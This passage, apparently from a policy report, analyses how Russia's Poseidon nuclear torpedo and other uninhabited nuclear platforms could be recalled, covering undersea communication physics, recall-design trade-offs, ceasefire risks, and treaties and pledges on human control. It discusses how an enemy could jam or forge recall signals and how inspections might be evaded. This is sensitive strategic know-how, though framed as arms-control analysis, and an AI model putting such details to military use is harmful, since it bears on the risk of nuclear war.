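Horowitz and colleagues calculated travel times for a Poseidon on a direct route at 70 knots. The table repeats their calculation, distance divided by speed, at the Pentagon's lower estimate of 56 knots and at 30 knots, a speed at which the vehicle would be much quieter.

| Launch point | Nautical miles to New York | At 70 knots | At 56 knots | At 30 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
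| Denmark Strait | 2,900 | 41 hours | 52 hours | 97 hours |
| Bear Island, Barents Sea | 4,000 | 57 hours | 71 hours | 133 hours |
| Near Bermuda | 750 | 10.5 hours | 13 hours | 25 hours |

Their paper gives the distances in "miles", but the times fit only if these are nautical miles. If they are ordinary miles, every journey would be about 13% shorter. The Russian news site Lenta.ru cites another estimate, by the magazine Army Recognition, of 90 hours for 10,000 km, or an average of 60 knots.

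An intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour, and a war is unlikely to end in that time. If, purely for illustration, a nuclear war lasts three days on average and is equally likely to end in each hour it continues, the chance that it ends during a journey of t hours is 1 − e^(−t/72). The chance is 0.7% for the missile, 51% for a Poseidon torpedo travelling from the Denmark Strait at 56 knots and 63% for one from Bear Island. Nobody knows how long such a war would last, but the torpedo is far more likely than the missile to still be travelling when it ends.

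### A ceasefire with a warhead on the way

Submarines have attacked after an order to stop. On 4 May 1945 Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered German submarines to cease hostilities. The next afternoon U-853 torpedoed the Black Point, a coal ship, off Rhode Island, killing 12 people. American warships sank the submarine with everyone aboard, so nobody knows whether its captain had missed the order or ignored it.

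If a government agreed to a ceasefire while a torpedo it could not recall was still under way, it would have to decide whether to tell the enemy. If it did, the enemy could evacuate the port and hunt for the torpedo, but might also conclude that the ceasefire was a trick. If it kept quiet, the explosion would look like a deliberate betrayal, and the enemy would probably retaliate.

Being able to recall the torpedo also affects bargaining. As long as Russia can turn it back, the United States has a reason to accept terms before it reaches the target city, but conceding will not save that city once nobody can stop the torpedo.

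Nilsen describes Poseidon as a weapon for use after the first exchange of warheads. Alexei Leonkov, a Russian military commentator quoted by Lenta.ru, also expects it to follow Russia's other strategic weapons. After a full-scale exchange, one more explosion on the coast would add relatively little to the destruction. In a limited nuclear war, where a few warheads had exploded but most cities were still standing, a Poseidon that arrived late could do far more harm than everything before it. In either case, it would be travelling when surviving leaders had the strongest reasons to look for a way to end the war.

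### Why radio barely reaches a deep torpedo

Seawater conducts electricity because of its dissolved salt, so a radio wave sets charges in the water moving and loses energy to them. Silicon Chip, an Australian electronics magazine, explains that lower frequencies lose less. Engineers measure the loss by the skin depth, the distance over which a signal's strength falls to about 37% of its starting value:

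δ = 1/√(πfμσ)

Here f is the frequency, μ is the magnetic permeability of the water (4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre) and σ is its conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre for seawater. At 20 kilohertz, in the very low frequency (VLF) band that navies use for submarines, the skin depth is about 1.8 metres. At 76 hertz, an extremely low frequency (ELF), it is about 29 metres. Satellite navigation signals have much higher frequencies, so they fade within a few centimetres.

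Singh and Pal's *Submarine Communications* gives 8 to 10 metres as the depth to which a submarine can receive VLF, while Space Academy, an educational website, puts the limit at about 20 metres. For ELF, Singh and Pal give roughly 100 metres, where, by the formula, the signal would have about 3% of its surface strength. At 1,000 metres, Poseidon's reported maximum depth, only about one part in a quadrillion would remain.

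A stronger transmitter would hardly increase the depth at which a Poseidon could receive a recall order. Russia has an 82-hertz transmitter on the Kola Peninsula whose signal, by one estimate, is about three times as strong as that of the former American system. That extra strength lets the signal reach only about 32 metres deeper. A Poseidon would have to rise close to the surface to receive the order, giving up the depth that protects it.

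It might also have to slow down, because submarines receive ELF through a long trailing wire, which at 56 knots would cause heavy drag and might break. The Federation of American Scientists' *Extremely Low Frequency Communications Program* notes that submarines have to travel slowly near the surface to receive conventional radio, which makes them easier to detect.

The transmitting antennas are another weak point, because lower frequencies require larger ones. A 76-hertz wave is almost 4,000 km long. The US Navy's ELF stations in Wisconsin and Michigan, which closed in 2004, had antennas many kilometres long but radiated only 2 to 5 watts, according to the Naval Submarine League, an American submarine association. An enemy can find such sites easily and would probably attack them early in a nuclear war, so they might be destroyed before leaders wanted to send a recall order.

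### Slow messages and no reply

The physicist Sherman Frankel proposed a recall system for missiles using a 32-bit code, a string of 32 ones and zeros. Frankel (1990) calculated in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* that a satellite could send such codes to missiles in space at 160 bits per second, or a fifth of a second per code, using a peak power of no more than 12 watts.

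The same code could take far longer to receive under water. *The Bat, the Whale, and the Secretive ELF*, published by the Association of Old Crows, a professional society for electronic warfare, cites estimates of 0.0001 to 1 bit per second for the American ELF system. In an early American test, a submerged submarine in the North Atlantic received ELF at 0.03 bits per second. At that rate, a 32-bit code would take 18 minutes. At the lowest estimate it would take 89 hours, by which time a Poseidon travelling from Bear Island at 56 knots would have arrived.

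A shorter code of eight bits would take under five minutes to send at 0.03 bits per second, but there are only 256 such codes, so an enemy with its own ELF transmitter might try them all. Few countries could build such a transmitter. The US Navy avoided long messages by using ELF as a "bell ringer", a brief signal for a submarine to come up and receive its orders at a higher frequency. A torpedo could also come up for its orders, but the second message could fail even if the first got through.

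Getting a reply from the torpedo may be harder than sending it a recall order. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Introduction to HF and Lower Frequencies* explains that VLF antennas are so large that navies use them mainly for one-way messages from shore. To reply, a torpedo would have to raise an antenna above the water or release a buoy, and its transmission could reveal its position. Without a reply, Moscow would not know whether the recall had worked and could not truthfully tell Washington that the city was safe.

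Disarming a missile by radio would be the cheapest method, but Frankel argued that it could not be the only option, because the target country would need convincing that the danger had passed. He suggested that a recalled cruise missile could disarm itself, turn towards an uninhabited area, climb to where radar could see it and switch on a beacon. A torpedo could do the equivalent by surfacing at an agreed place and transmitting its position, so that the enemy could watch or sink it.

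### Signalling by sound

Sound travels much further than radio under water. In 1991 scientists lowered sound sources into the sea near Heard Island, in the southern Indian Ocean, and receivers off both coasts of North America detected the signals. At roughly 1.5 km per second, sound would cover the 2,900 nautical miles from the Denmark Strait to New York in about an hour. An acoustic recall across an ocean is therefore physically possible, though a torpedo would probably have to slow down at set times to hear the signal over its own noise.

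Ordinary underwater communication has a much shorter range. The Office of Naval Research's *Naval Research Reviews* (1974) credits a US Navy laboratory with inventing an underwater telephone that let submarines talk to each other and to ships. A ship could use a similar device to recall a torpedo, but it would first have to get near the torpedo, which Russia designed to be hard to find. Horowitz and colleagues note that longer links rely on relays at the surface or in the air, which an enemy can jam.

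Sailors can also misunderstand underwater signals. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to signal the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signals, but the crew apparently never received it. The submarine was out of radio contact and carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing until Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer aboard, calmed him. An uninhabited torpedo would have no one aboard to correct such a mistake and would respond however its programmers had chosen.

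### Four recall designs

Engineers have to choose in advance what a weapon will do if no message arrives. Each choice sacrifices part of the always-never dilemma.

| Design | What happens if the signal fails | Which demand it sacrifices | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | There is no signal to fail, and the weapon attacks | "Never": nobody can stop a mistaken launch | There is no recall signal to forge |
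| Recall on command | The weapon attacks, even after a ceasefire | "Never" | By forging the recall |
| Strike only on a confirming signal | The weapon does not attack | "Always" | By jamming the signal or destroying the transmitter |
| Disarm unless renewed | The weapon disarms itself at the next deadline | "Always", and more often, since several messages must arrive | By blocking the renewals for long enough |

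With recall on command, the enemy has no reason to jam the message, because it wants the weapon to turn back. If the recall fails, the more likely cause is that the enemy has already destroyed the transmitter for other reasons. With either of the last two designs, the enemy can protect itself by silencing the transmitter.

Suppose that a Poseidon has a 52-hour journey and each message has a 90% chance of reaching it. If leaders send one recall message, there is a 10% chance that the Poseidon attacks anyway. If it needs one confirming signal before it can attack, there is a 10% chance that an attack leaders want does not happen. If it needs a renewal every ten hours, all five renewals must arrive for the attack to go ahead, and the chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

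Engineers could make the renewal design more forgiving by having the weapon disarm only after it misses two renewals in a row. This would raise the chance that it completes an intended attack to about 96%, but leaders would have to call off an attack earlier. They would need to withhold the last two renewals, starting at least 12 hours before arrival, whereas under the strict rule they need to withhold only the last one, two hours before arrival.

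These figures assume that messages fail independently. If an enemy destroyed the only transmitter, every later renewal would fail and even the forgiving design would disarm. A state that wants Poseidon to retaliate after an attack has killed its leaders and wrecked its radio stations therefore has a strong reason to choose one of the first two designs, which are also the worst for ending a war.

The United States had to decide whether to equip its missiles to be destroyed in flight. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser on what Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, decided. Test missiles usually carried explosives that an officer could set off by radio if the missile went off course. The command refused to put these explosives on operational missiles because it feared the Soviet Union might find a way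 to blow up all the missiles in flight.

Frankel thought that good codes could deal with this fear. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an enemy allowed 100 guesses would have about one chance in 43 million of finding it. Spies might still steal the codes, so he proposed splitting them between sites to make theft harder. He also suggested that states could use the system differently in peacetime and crises than in war. A state that switched it off in wartime could still use it to stop an accidental launch in peacetime, but not to stop a torpedo after a ceasefire.

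Poseidon's recall arrangements are not public, so nobody outside the Russian programme can say which of these designs it uses, if any. Leonkov said that a Poseidon strike was impossible to cancel, but he is a commentator, not an official spokesman. He was explaining why an enemy could neither reach nor catch the weapon, so he may have meant only that the enemy could not stop it. The question is becoming more urgent because Putin said in July 2026, according to RIA Novosti, that Russia was moving towards finishing Poseidon and putting it on combat duty. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a recall function, if Poseidon has one, could fail or give hackers a way in.

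A recalled Poseidon would also need somewhere to go. If it turned round after 30 hours, it would need another 30 to get back, and an enemy that detected it might not believe it was leaving. Sinking to the seabed would end the voyage sooner but would leave its reactor and warhead there for someone to recover.

### A weapon waiting on the seabed

If Russia deployed the reported seabed version, the first signal to the weapon would have to be an order to launch. If that signal failed, the weapon would stay where it was, so before launch this arrangement sacrifices "always", the requirement that a weapon work whenever it is ordered to. Once the torpedo was under way, Russia would face the same choice of recall designs as with one fired from a submarine.

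A container that stays in one place is easier to contact than a moving torpedo. Russia could connect it by cable to the shore or to an antenna floating near the surface. A cable carries messages both ways almost instantly, so commanders could check the weapon's condition and confirm that it had received an order. But an enemy could find the cable and cut it, or follow it to the weapon.

Cables also break by accident, most often because of fishing gear and ships' anchors. If the weapon needed a signal to start, a broken cable would only disable it. A state that feared losing its deterrent this way could instead set the weapon to launch when contact stopped, but then an accidental break could start a nuclear war. There is no public evidence that Russia has chosen this for Poseidon, and even Perimeter is usually said to have required signs of a nuclear explosion as well as lost contact with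 the General Staff.

The "disarm unless renewed" design suits a seabed weapon better than a moving one, at least in peacetime. A seabed weapon's permission to launch might expire after 30 days unless a ship or shore station renewed it, so a forgotten or lost weapon would eventually become unable to attack by itself. But a 30-day limit would not stop a torpedo that had just been launched.

Placing the container near its target would reduce the ceasefire problem. From 200 nautical miles away, a Poseidon at 56 knots would arrive in under four hours, so Russian leaders could put off the launch much longer. The shorter journey would also remove most of the reassurance the other side gets from a slow weapon.

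### When slowness helps

A torpedo that takes two days to cross the ocean and cannot reach inland missile silos is badly suited to a disarming first strike. If the enemy noticed the launch, it could send submarines to sea from threatened ports and put its other forces on alert. A country facing only slow weapons would also have less reason to launch on warning, because its leaders could spend hours checking a report before they had to act.

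This reassurance depends on the enemy knowing about the launch. If a Poseidon left unnoticed, Russia could time its arrival to coincide with a missile attack, and the long journey would give the United States no extra warning. Russian leaders would have to commit to the attack two days in advance, unless they had a reliable way to recall the torpedo if their plans changed. A recall function that helps to end a war could therefore also make a surprise attack easier to plan.

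Slowness can also push leaders to act sooner. They can launch a missile half an hour before they want it to arrive, but a torpedo that needs two days must leave two days ahead. Leaders who expected a war might therefore launch the torpedo during the crisis. This would resemble putting a bomber in the air if the torpedo had a working recall system. Otherwise, they would have committed their country to a nuclear strike while war could still be avoided.

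The case for a slow weapon is much stronger when a state launches in retaliation, tells the enemy the weapon is coming, and can prove that it has turned the weapon back. Both sides then have a reason to settle before the weapon arrives. If the state cannot recall it, the enemy can still use the time to evacuate ports and search the sea for the weapon, but negotiators cannot save the target by making a deal. A nuclear-armed drone would suit such bargaining better than a torpedo, because its operators can usually reach it by radio and the enemy's radar may show it turning back.

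## Rules, pledges and proposed limits

No treaty binding on a nuclear-armed state prohibits it from sending a nuclear-armed drone or robotic submarine on patrol. Several nuclear powers have promised that people will decide when to use nuclear weapons, but this doesn't rule out uninhabited platforms, because someone in a command post can make that decision about a weapon thousands of kilometres away. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and its limits never applied to Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone. Inspectors could check a ban on uninhabited launch platforms more easily than they could check software, but the states most interested in such weapons have the least reason to accept a ban.

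### What the nuclear powers have promised

The United States, Britain, France and China have publicly committed to human control of nuclear use. In the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found no clear official position from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea.

| Commitment | Operative words | Legal force |
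|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A person must take part in every step "critical to informing and executing decisions" by the president on nuclear use | Policy, which a new administration can change |
| British Defence AI Strategy, 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Policy |
| American, British and French joint paper, 2022 | "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | Political statement |
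| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Binding inside the Pentagon |
| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions | Policy written into law |
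| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained over" nuclear command systems | Not binding |

A nuclear-armed drone could comply with all of these commitments. Suppose it takes off with a bomb, steers itself for two days and attacks only if the president sends a coded order. People would still decide whether to use the weapon. If the link failed and the drone carried its bomb into a third country, its owner would still have kept the commitments, because nobody had decided to use it.

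In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Michael Depp and Paul Scharre argue that nuclear surety requires "direct, physical human control over nuclear weapons" until leaders decide to strike, but no government has promised this.

The American posture review comes closest to ruling out uninhabited delivery platforms, because it also covers actions that execute a decision. A strict reader could argue that a bomber pilot who releases a weapon is executing the president's decision, so no machine may replace the pilot. But American officials have never treated their own ballistic missiles, which have no pilot, as a breach. Depp and Scharre ask whether the review's wording covers only the people around the president or also those further down the chain of command, and urge the Pentagon to settle the question.

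Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's general policy on autonomy in weapons. Under its original 2012 version, if communications fail, a weapon on an uninhabited platform must not choose and attack targets that an authorised person has not already selected. This rule would prevent a drone from hunting for targets on its own after losing contact, but not from continuing to patrol with its bomb or even attacking a city that planners picked before take-off.

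The 2025 defence act also says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Lawyers could argue that a crew's custody of a weapon is such a safeguard, but the provision concerns AI, and an ordinary if-then autopilot might not count as AI. In 2023 members of Congress introduced a stronger bill that would have cut off funding for any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control", but it did not become law.

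These American commitments date from President Biden's term, and his successor can replace the review or the directive without Congress's approval. Horowitz (2026) still cited the 2022 review as the American position in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

### A UN resolution the nuclear powers would not support

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution adopted in December, called for human control over nuclear command systems. It also urged nuclear powers to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

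The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to a United Nations press release. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

American, British and French diplomats voted against an Assembly text that quoted their own governments' pledges. One likely reason is that its demand covers entire systems of command, control and communications, while the pledges cover only decisions to use a weapon and the actions critical to them. The vote suggests that the three governments want to define human control themselves, without proving that they have abandoned it.

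Some countries without nuclear weapons object to such pledges for a different reason. In 2023 the United States proposed a declaration on responsible military AI, then dropped a sentence on human control of nuclear use while seeking support for the declaration. According to Su and colleagues, officials from non-nuclear states had worried privately that the sentence might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. Sixty countries have since endorsed the version without that sentence.

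The resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly session that opened in September 2026. A second resolution would still not be binding, and it would cover drones only if governments agreed that a drone's radio link and flight computer are part of the nuclear command system.

### What New START counted

New START took effect in 2011. It limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

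New START defined a heavy bomber by its range and weapons, so an uninhabited bomber able to fly more than 8,000 km would have counted like any other. The treaty would therefore have limited the number of such aircraft without requiring them to carry a crew.

The treaty's limits did not apply to Poseidon because it is neither a ballistic missile nor an aircraft, and they did not apply to Burevestnik because it is a ground-launched cruise missile. Either government could raise a new kind of strategic weapon in the treaty's joint commission, but it could not force the other to count that weapon.

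When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, its caps ended, along with the legal basis for inspections, data exchanges and the joint commission. Less was lost in practice that day, because inspections had already stopped in 2020 due to the pandemic and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. For uninhabited weapons, the main loss is that a future drone bomber would no longer fall under any limit.

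### Two places where unattended weapons are already illegal

Two treaties prohibit states from leaving nuclear weapons unattended in certain places. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids placing them in orbit. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids placing them, or installations for launching them, on the ocean floor beyond a 12-nautical-mile coastal zone. Russia and the United States are parties to both.

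The Seabed Treaty would limit where Russia could place Skif, the reported version of Poseidon that waits in a container on the sea floor. Putting such a container in the middle of the Atlantic would almost certainly break the treaty, but Russia could legally place one within 12 miles of its own coast.

It is harder to say whether the treaty covers a Poseidon resting on the seabed without a container. When the United States joined the treaty, its officials said that a submarine sitting on the seabed would count as a ship, not as an installation. Russia could claim the same for a self-propelled torpedo, and anyone wanting to challenge that claim would first have to find the weapon.

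Both treaties banned weapons before any state had come to depend on them. Su and colleagues argue for acting similarly early on autonomous nuclear weapons, since they believe none are in operation yet.

### Whether the Geneva talks would reach nuclear weapons

Countries have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. In November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not commit to binding rules. About 100 countries wanted them, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026).

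The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the expert group that prepared for the talks told delegates that the group's mandate lay within the Convention's "objectives and purpose". A government that wanted to exclude nuclear weapons from the talks could cite that mandate and the Convention's name.

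Even if the rules extended to nuclear weapons, they might not cover most uninhabited nuclear platforms. The expert group's December 2025 draft, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), described an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. A drone that waits for an order to attack a city chosen by planners would not meet this definition, and a Poseidon heading for the coordinates of a port probably would not either.

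A Poseidon torpedo sent to find an aircraft carrier by itself would fit the draft's description. Telling it to look for a carrier would not exempt it, because the draft also covers weapons for which a person sets only the parameters of the target. But there is less evidence for this version of Poseidon than for any other.

The Convention's members decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block any text that restricted its nuclear forces. Su and colleagues recommend discussing human control of nuclear weapons separately, for instance through a UN study.

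### Banning uninhabited launch platforms

Kahn (2022), in *Mending the “Broken Arrow”*, proposed that nuclear powers agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms. She thought a treaty unlikely and suggested a joint declaration by the five main nuclear powers, which they could revise as technology changed. A ban that states obeyed would prevent the accidents particular to uncrewed patrols, such as a nuclear-armed drone straying over a border or coming down in a hostile country.

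The wording of a pledge would decide whether it covered Russia's new weapons. Depp and Scharre want the United States to renounce nuclear weapons on "two-way, recoverable uncrewed platforms". Russia's Poseidon is one of their main reasons for concern, but it makes a one-way journey, so Russia could sign the same pledge without giving up Poseidon.

A similar problem arose with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. Russia argued that American armed drones fitted this definition and were therefore illegal. The United States replied that drones, unlike missiles, return after a mission. The two governments had not settled the argument when the treaty ended in 2019.

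Negotiators could avoid the dispute by writing a custody rule, barring states from letting a nuclear weapon leave the control of people on the spot before leaders have ordered its use. The rule would cover a drone on patrol, a Burevestnik circling until an order came, and a Poseidon waiting on the seabed. States could still keep missiles in guarded silos or fire a Poseidon from a submarine in wartime.

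A ban on uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to verify than a rule about autonomy, because inspectors can see whether an aircraft has a cockpit, seats and an oxygen supply. Horowitz notes that nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is. To check what an aircraft's software does, inspectors would need access to some of its owner's most secret code, and the owner could load a different version the next day.

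Optional crewing takes away much of this advantage. A cockpit in a B-21 shows an inspector that the bomber can carry pilots, but not that it will carry them on its next flight. Governments could agree to remove remote-control equipment from nuclear bombers, or let observers watch crews board during exercises. But the equipment might be small, and air forces closely guard the electronics of stealth bombers. No state would admit observers to its bomber bases in a crisis either, so for these aircraft the ban would rest largely on trust.

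Su and colleagues are ambivalent about whether states would accept such limits. They offer a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons as an example of a "concrete and easily achievable goal", yet they also consider blanket bans on capabilities unlikely because states want the advantages. The evidence better supports the second judgement. In 2022, Kahn could argue that restrictions would not require any state to give up an existing capability. That is harder to argue now that Russia has launched a submarine designed for Poseidon and announced a test of the weapon's reactor at sea.

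### Keeping nuclear warheads off dual-capable drones

A narrower rule would let states keep large armed drones but ban nuclear warheads on them. Its main benefit would be that someone who saw a drone of a known type approaching would not have to wonder whether it was nuclear-armed. Su and colleagues suggest that a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons might have to cover all dual-capable platforms, because a state could otherwise evade it by calling its drones conventional.

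A drone's size does not show whether it is dual-capable. The American W80 cruise-missile warhead weighs about 130 kg, and a Reaper can carry more than ten times that. A ban on every drone able to lift a nuclear warhead would therefore outlaw much of the world's conventional drone fleet, which no major military would accept.

Equipment is a better test, because an aircraft that carries nuclear bombs needs special wiring and controls to unlock and arm them. Inspectors could check that a drone lacks these and that its base has no nuclear storage. They could also check the drone's weapons. New START allowed inspectors to use radiation detectors at close range to confirm an owner's declaration that an object was not nuclear.

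A few inspections would detect a violation only some of the time. If one drone in a fleet of twelve has illegal wiring and inspectors examine three at random, they have a 25% chance of picking it. After four such visits, the chance that they have found it at least once is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. This assumes that the owner can't hide the drone before the inspectors arrive and that they would recognise the wiring.

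The owner could also install the equipment later. The United States converted some B-52s to conventional use under New START, and Russia complained that the conversions were reversible. A drone would raise the same suspicion, and in a war technicians might need only days to refit one.

Some states would refuse inspections because uncertainty about their drones helps them. An enemy that suspects a drone of carrying a nuclear weapon may treat it more carefully. Other states would object to showing foreign inspectors the inside of a conventional drone that they use in combat.

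### Requiring recall or disarming

Frankel's 1990 proposal for missiles that their owners could disarm after launch is the most detailed plan of this kind. The same feature in torpedoes and drones could stop a weapon launched by mistake, or an attack still under way when a war ended. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies pledged to build what commentators called a kill switch for dangerous AI models, and Su and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism could serve as a fail-safe for nuclear weapons.

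Other governments would struggle to verify that a recall system worked. The owner could invite them to watch a test launch with a dummy warhead and let them choose when to send the recall. A successful test would show that the owner had a recall system, but not that it had fitted one to every weapon or would leave them switched on in wartime. Foreign observers could not inspect the recall codes either, because anyone who knew them could disarm the force.

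Fear of such a hidden weakness affects even offers of help. According to press reports in 2007, American officials had considered giving Pakistan code locks for its nuclear weapons. Lawyers saw a problem under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Pakistani officials suspected that the devices might contain a secret switch. Horowitz suggests sharing technology that makes weapons safer without making them more capable, but concedes that it is unclear how this would work.

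A government could fit a recall system for its own protection, without any agreement. The reason for a treaty is that the other side needs to believe a recalled weapon is harmless, but inspection can do little to assure it of that.

### Limiting patrols

A state that would not give up nuclear-armed drones might still agree to fly them less often or further away. Flying fewer hours lowers the risk of a crash. At the illustrative loss rate used earlier, flying one drone for one month a year instead of all year would cut the chance of at least one crash in ten years from 83% to about 14%.

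Keeping the drones far from a rival's coast would help the rival tell a patrol from an attack. If the limit were 1,500 km, a drone flying at 600 km/h would need two and a half hours to reach the coast after crossing it. The rival would know that any drone inside the limit was either attacking or out of control, and would have time to ask the state that launched it which was true.

India and Pakistan already have a rule of this type in a 1991 agreement that requires their combat aircraft to stay at least 10 km from each other's airspace. A 1989 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on dangerous military activities provided for "special caution areas" in which their forces would take extra care. Horowitz lists limits on military operations as one of the four common kinds of confidence-building measure, steps that rivals take to make an unintended war less likely.

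Countries can use radar to enforce a limit on where drones patrol only if the radar can detect them, and a state might want its nuclear-armed drone to be stealthy. The owner could fit a beacon that broadcast the drone's position, but an enemy could use the signal to target it. Other countries would have almost no way to check a patrol limit under water.

A limit on flying time would reduce the number of crashes, but not the danger of a misunderstanding during a crisis. The owner would save its permitted hours for a crisis, when it most wanted its drones in the air and other countries were most likely to misread them.

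### Notification and incident agreements

Horowitz proposes an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their warships and aircraft had been harassing each other, and some had collided. The two governments agreed on signals, promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, and had naval officers meet every year to review complaints. Horowitz judges that the 1972 agreement made accidental conflict less likely, "albeit mildly".

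The proposed agreement would have governments share information about deployed autonomous systems and warn each other when one malfunctions. The collision between a Russian fighter and an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea suggests that older agreements would need changes to protect uncrewed vehicles. A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles, but not of drones or torpedoes.

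A warning helps less if an attacker is likely to send the same message. In the earlier example of a drone approaching during a crisis, a believable explanation cut the estimated chance of an attack from 69% to 31%. An explanation twenty times as likely without an attack as with one would cut it to 10%, the level before the sighting. If attackers sent false explanations as often as honest owners sent true ones, the estimate would stay at 69%.

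So the agreement would work best if a state had to give up something to send a false message. A state that had lost control of a drone could transmit the drone's last known position and invite the other side to shoot it down. A state attacking with a single drone would be unlikely to do that, though one attacking with twenty might sacrifice one to gain time.

An incident agreement needs little formal verification, because each side can see whether the other calls when something goes wrong. It also doesn't require states to give up any weapons, which makes it the easiest joint measure to accept. Governments might still refuse to reveal faults that an enemy could exploit, or patrols whose value depends on secrecy. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. It would also depend on governments using the communication channels they already have. According to Pakistan, India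 did not use the military hotline between them after its accidental missile launch in March 2022.

### Unilateral restraint

Depp and Scharre call for the United States to renounce uninhabited nuclear launch platforms unilaterally as a first step. They point out that General Rand's preference for a crew in the B-21 is only an officer's opinion, and that an official policy would guide the engineers now designing large drones and underwater vehicles. The policy would directly prevent accidents with American platforms of this kind, and might discourage other states from building them.

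One precedent cited for a unilateral pledge against nuclear-armed drones is the Biden administration's promise in April 2022 not to carry out anti-satellite tests that create debris. More than thirty countries followed, but Russia and China did not. The precedent suggests that a unilateral pledge spreads mostly among countries friendly to the United States, few of which have nuclear weapons.

The pledges that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged at the end of the Cold War are a better precedent. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert and ordered most short-range nuclear weapons home from ships and foreign bases. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps eight days later. The exchange was fast because it required no treaty negotiations, but it included no inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia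 had done everything it had promised.

Other countries would have no way to verify an American pledge about an optionally crewed bomber, and a later president could withdraw it. Congress could make the pledge last longer by forbidding the Pentagon to spend money on certifying uninhabited platforms for nuclear weapons. In the 1980s, Congress passed a comparable law requiring "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" before strategic missile defences could fire.

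Policymakers are reluctant to give up a technology that might become useful, and some would rather keep it to trade for Russian concessions. Russia would probably concede little in return, because US Air Force commanders have said they prefer crews, and the United States would be giving up something it does not plan to build.

### What Russia and North Korea might accept

Horowitz expects states that are less sure of their second-strike capability to be less willing to sign agreements on human control. The same reasoning applies to limits on uninhabited platforms, because a government that built one for fear of losing its ability to retaliate would be giving up the weapon meant to protect that ability. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in 2009, so a rule that depended on inspection would be unlikely to work there.

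Russia might trade Poseidon for limits on American missile defences, which are its stated reason for the weapon. But in 2002 the United States left the treaty that limited those defences, and it now plans a much larger system. A cap on the number of Poseidons would be more modest than a ban, and fairly easy to check while the weapon needs special submarines. Satellite images can show how many of these submarines are in port, and inspectors could count the launchers on each. If Russia began to use seabed containers, counting the launchers on submarines would no longer show how many Poseidons it had deployed.

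A ban limited to recoverable launch platforms might suit Russia, which could keep Poseidon and Burevestnik and has no uninhabited bomber to give up before the 2040s. The United States would lose the option of flying a nuclear-armed B-21 without a crew. American negotiators would have to decide whether preventing future nuclear-armed drones was worth signing a rule that allowed Poseidon.
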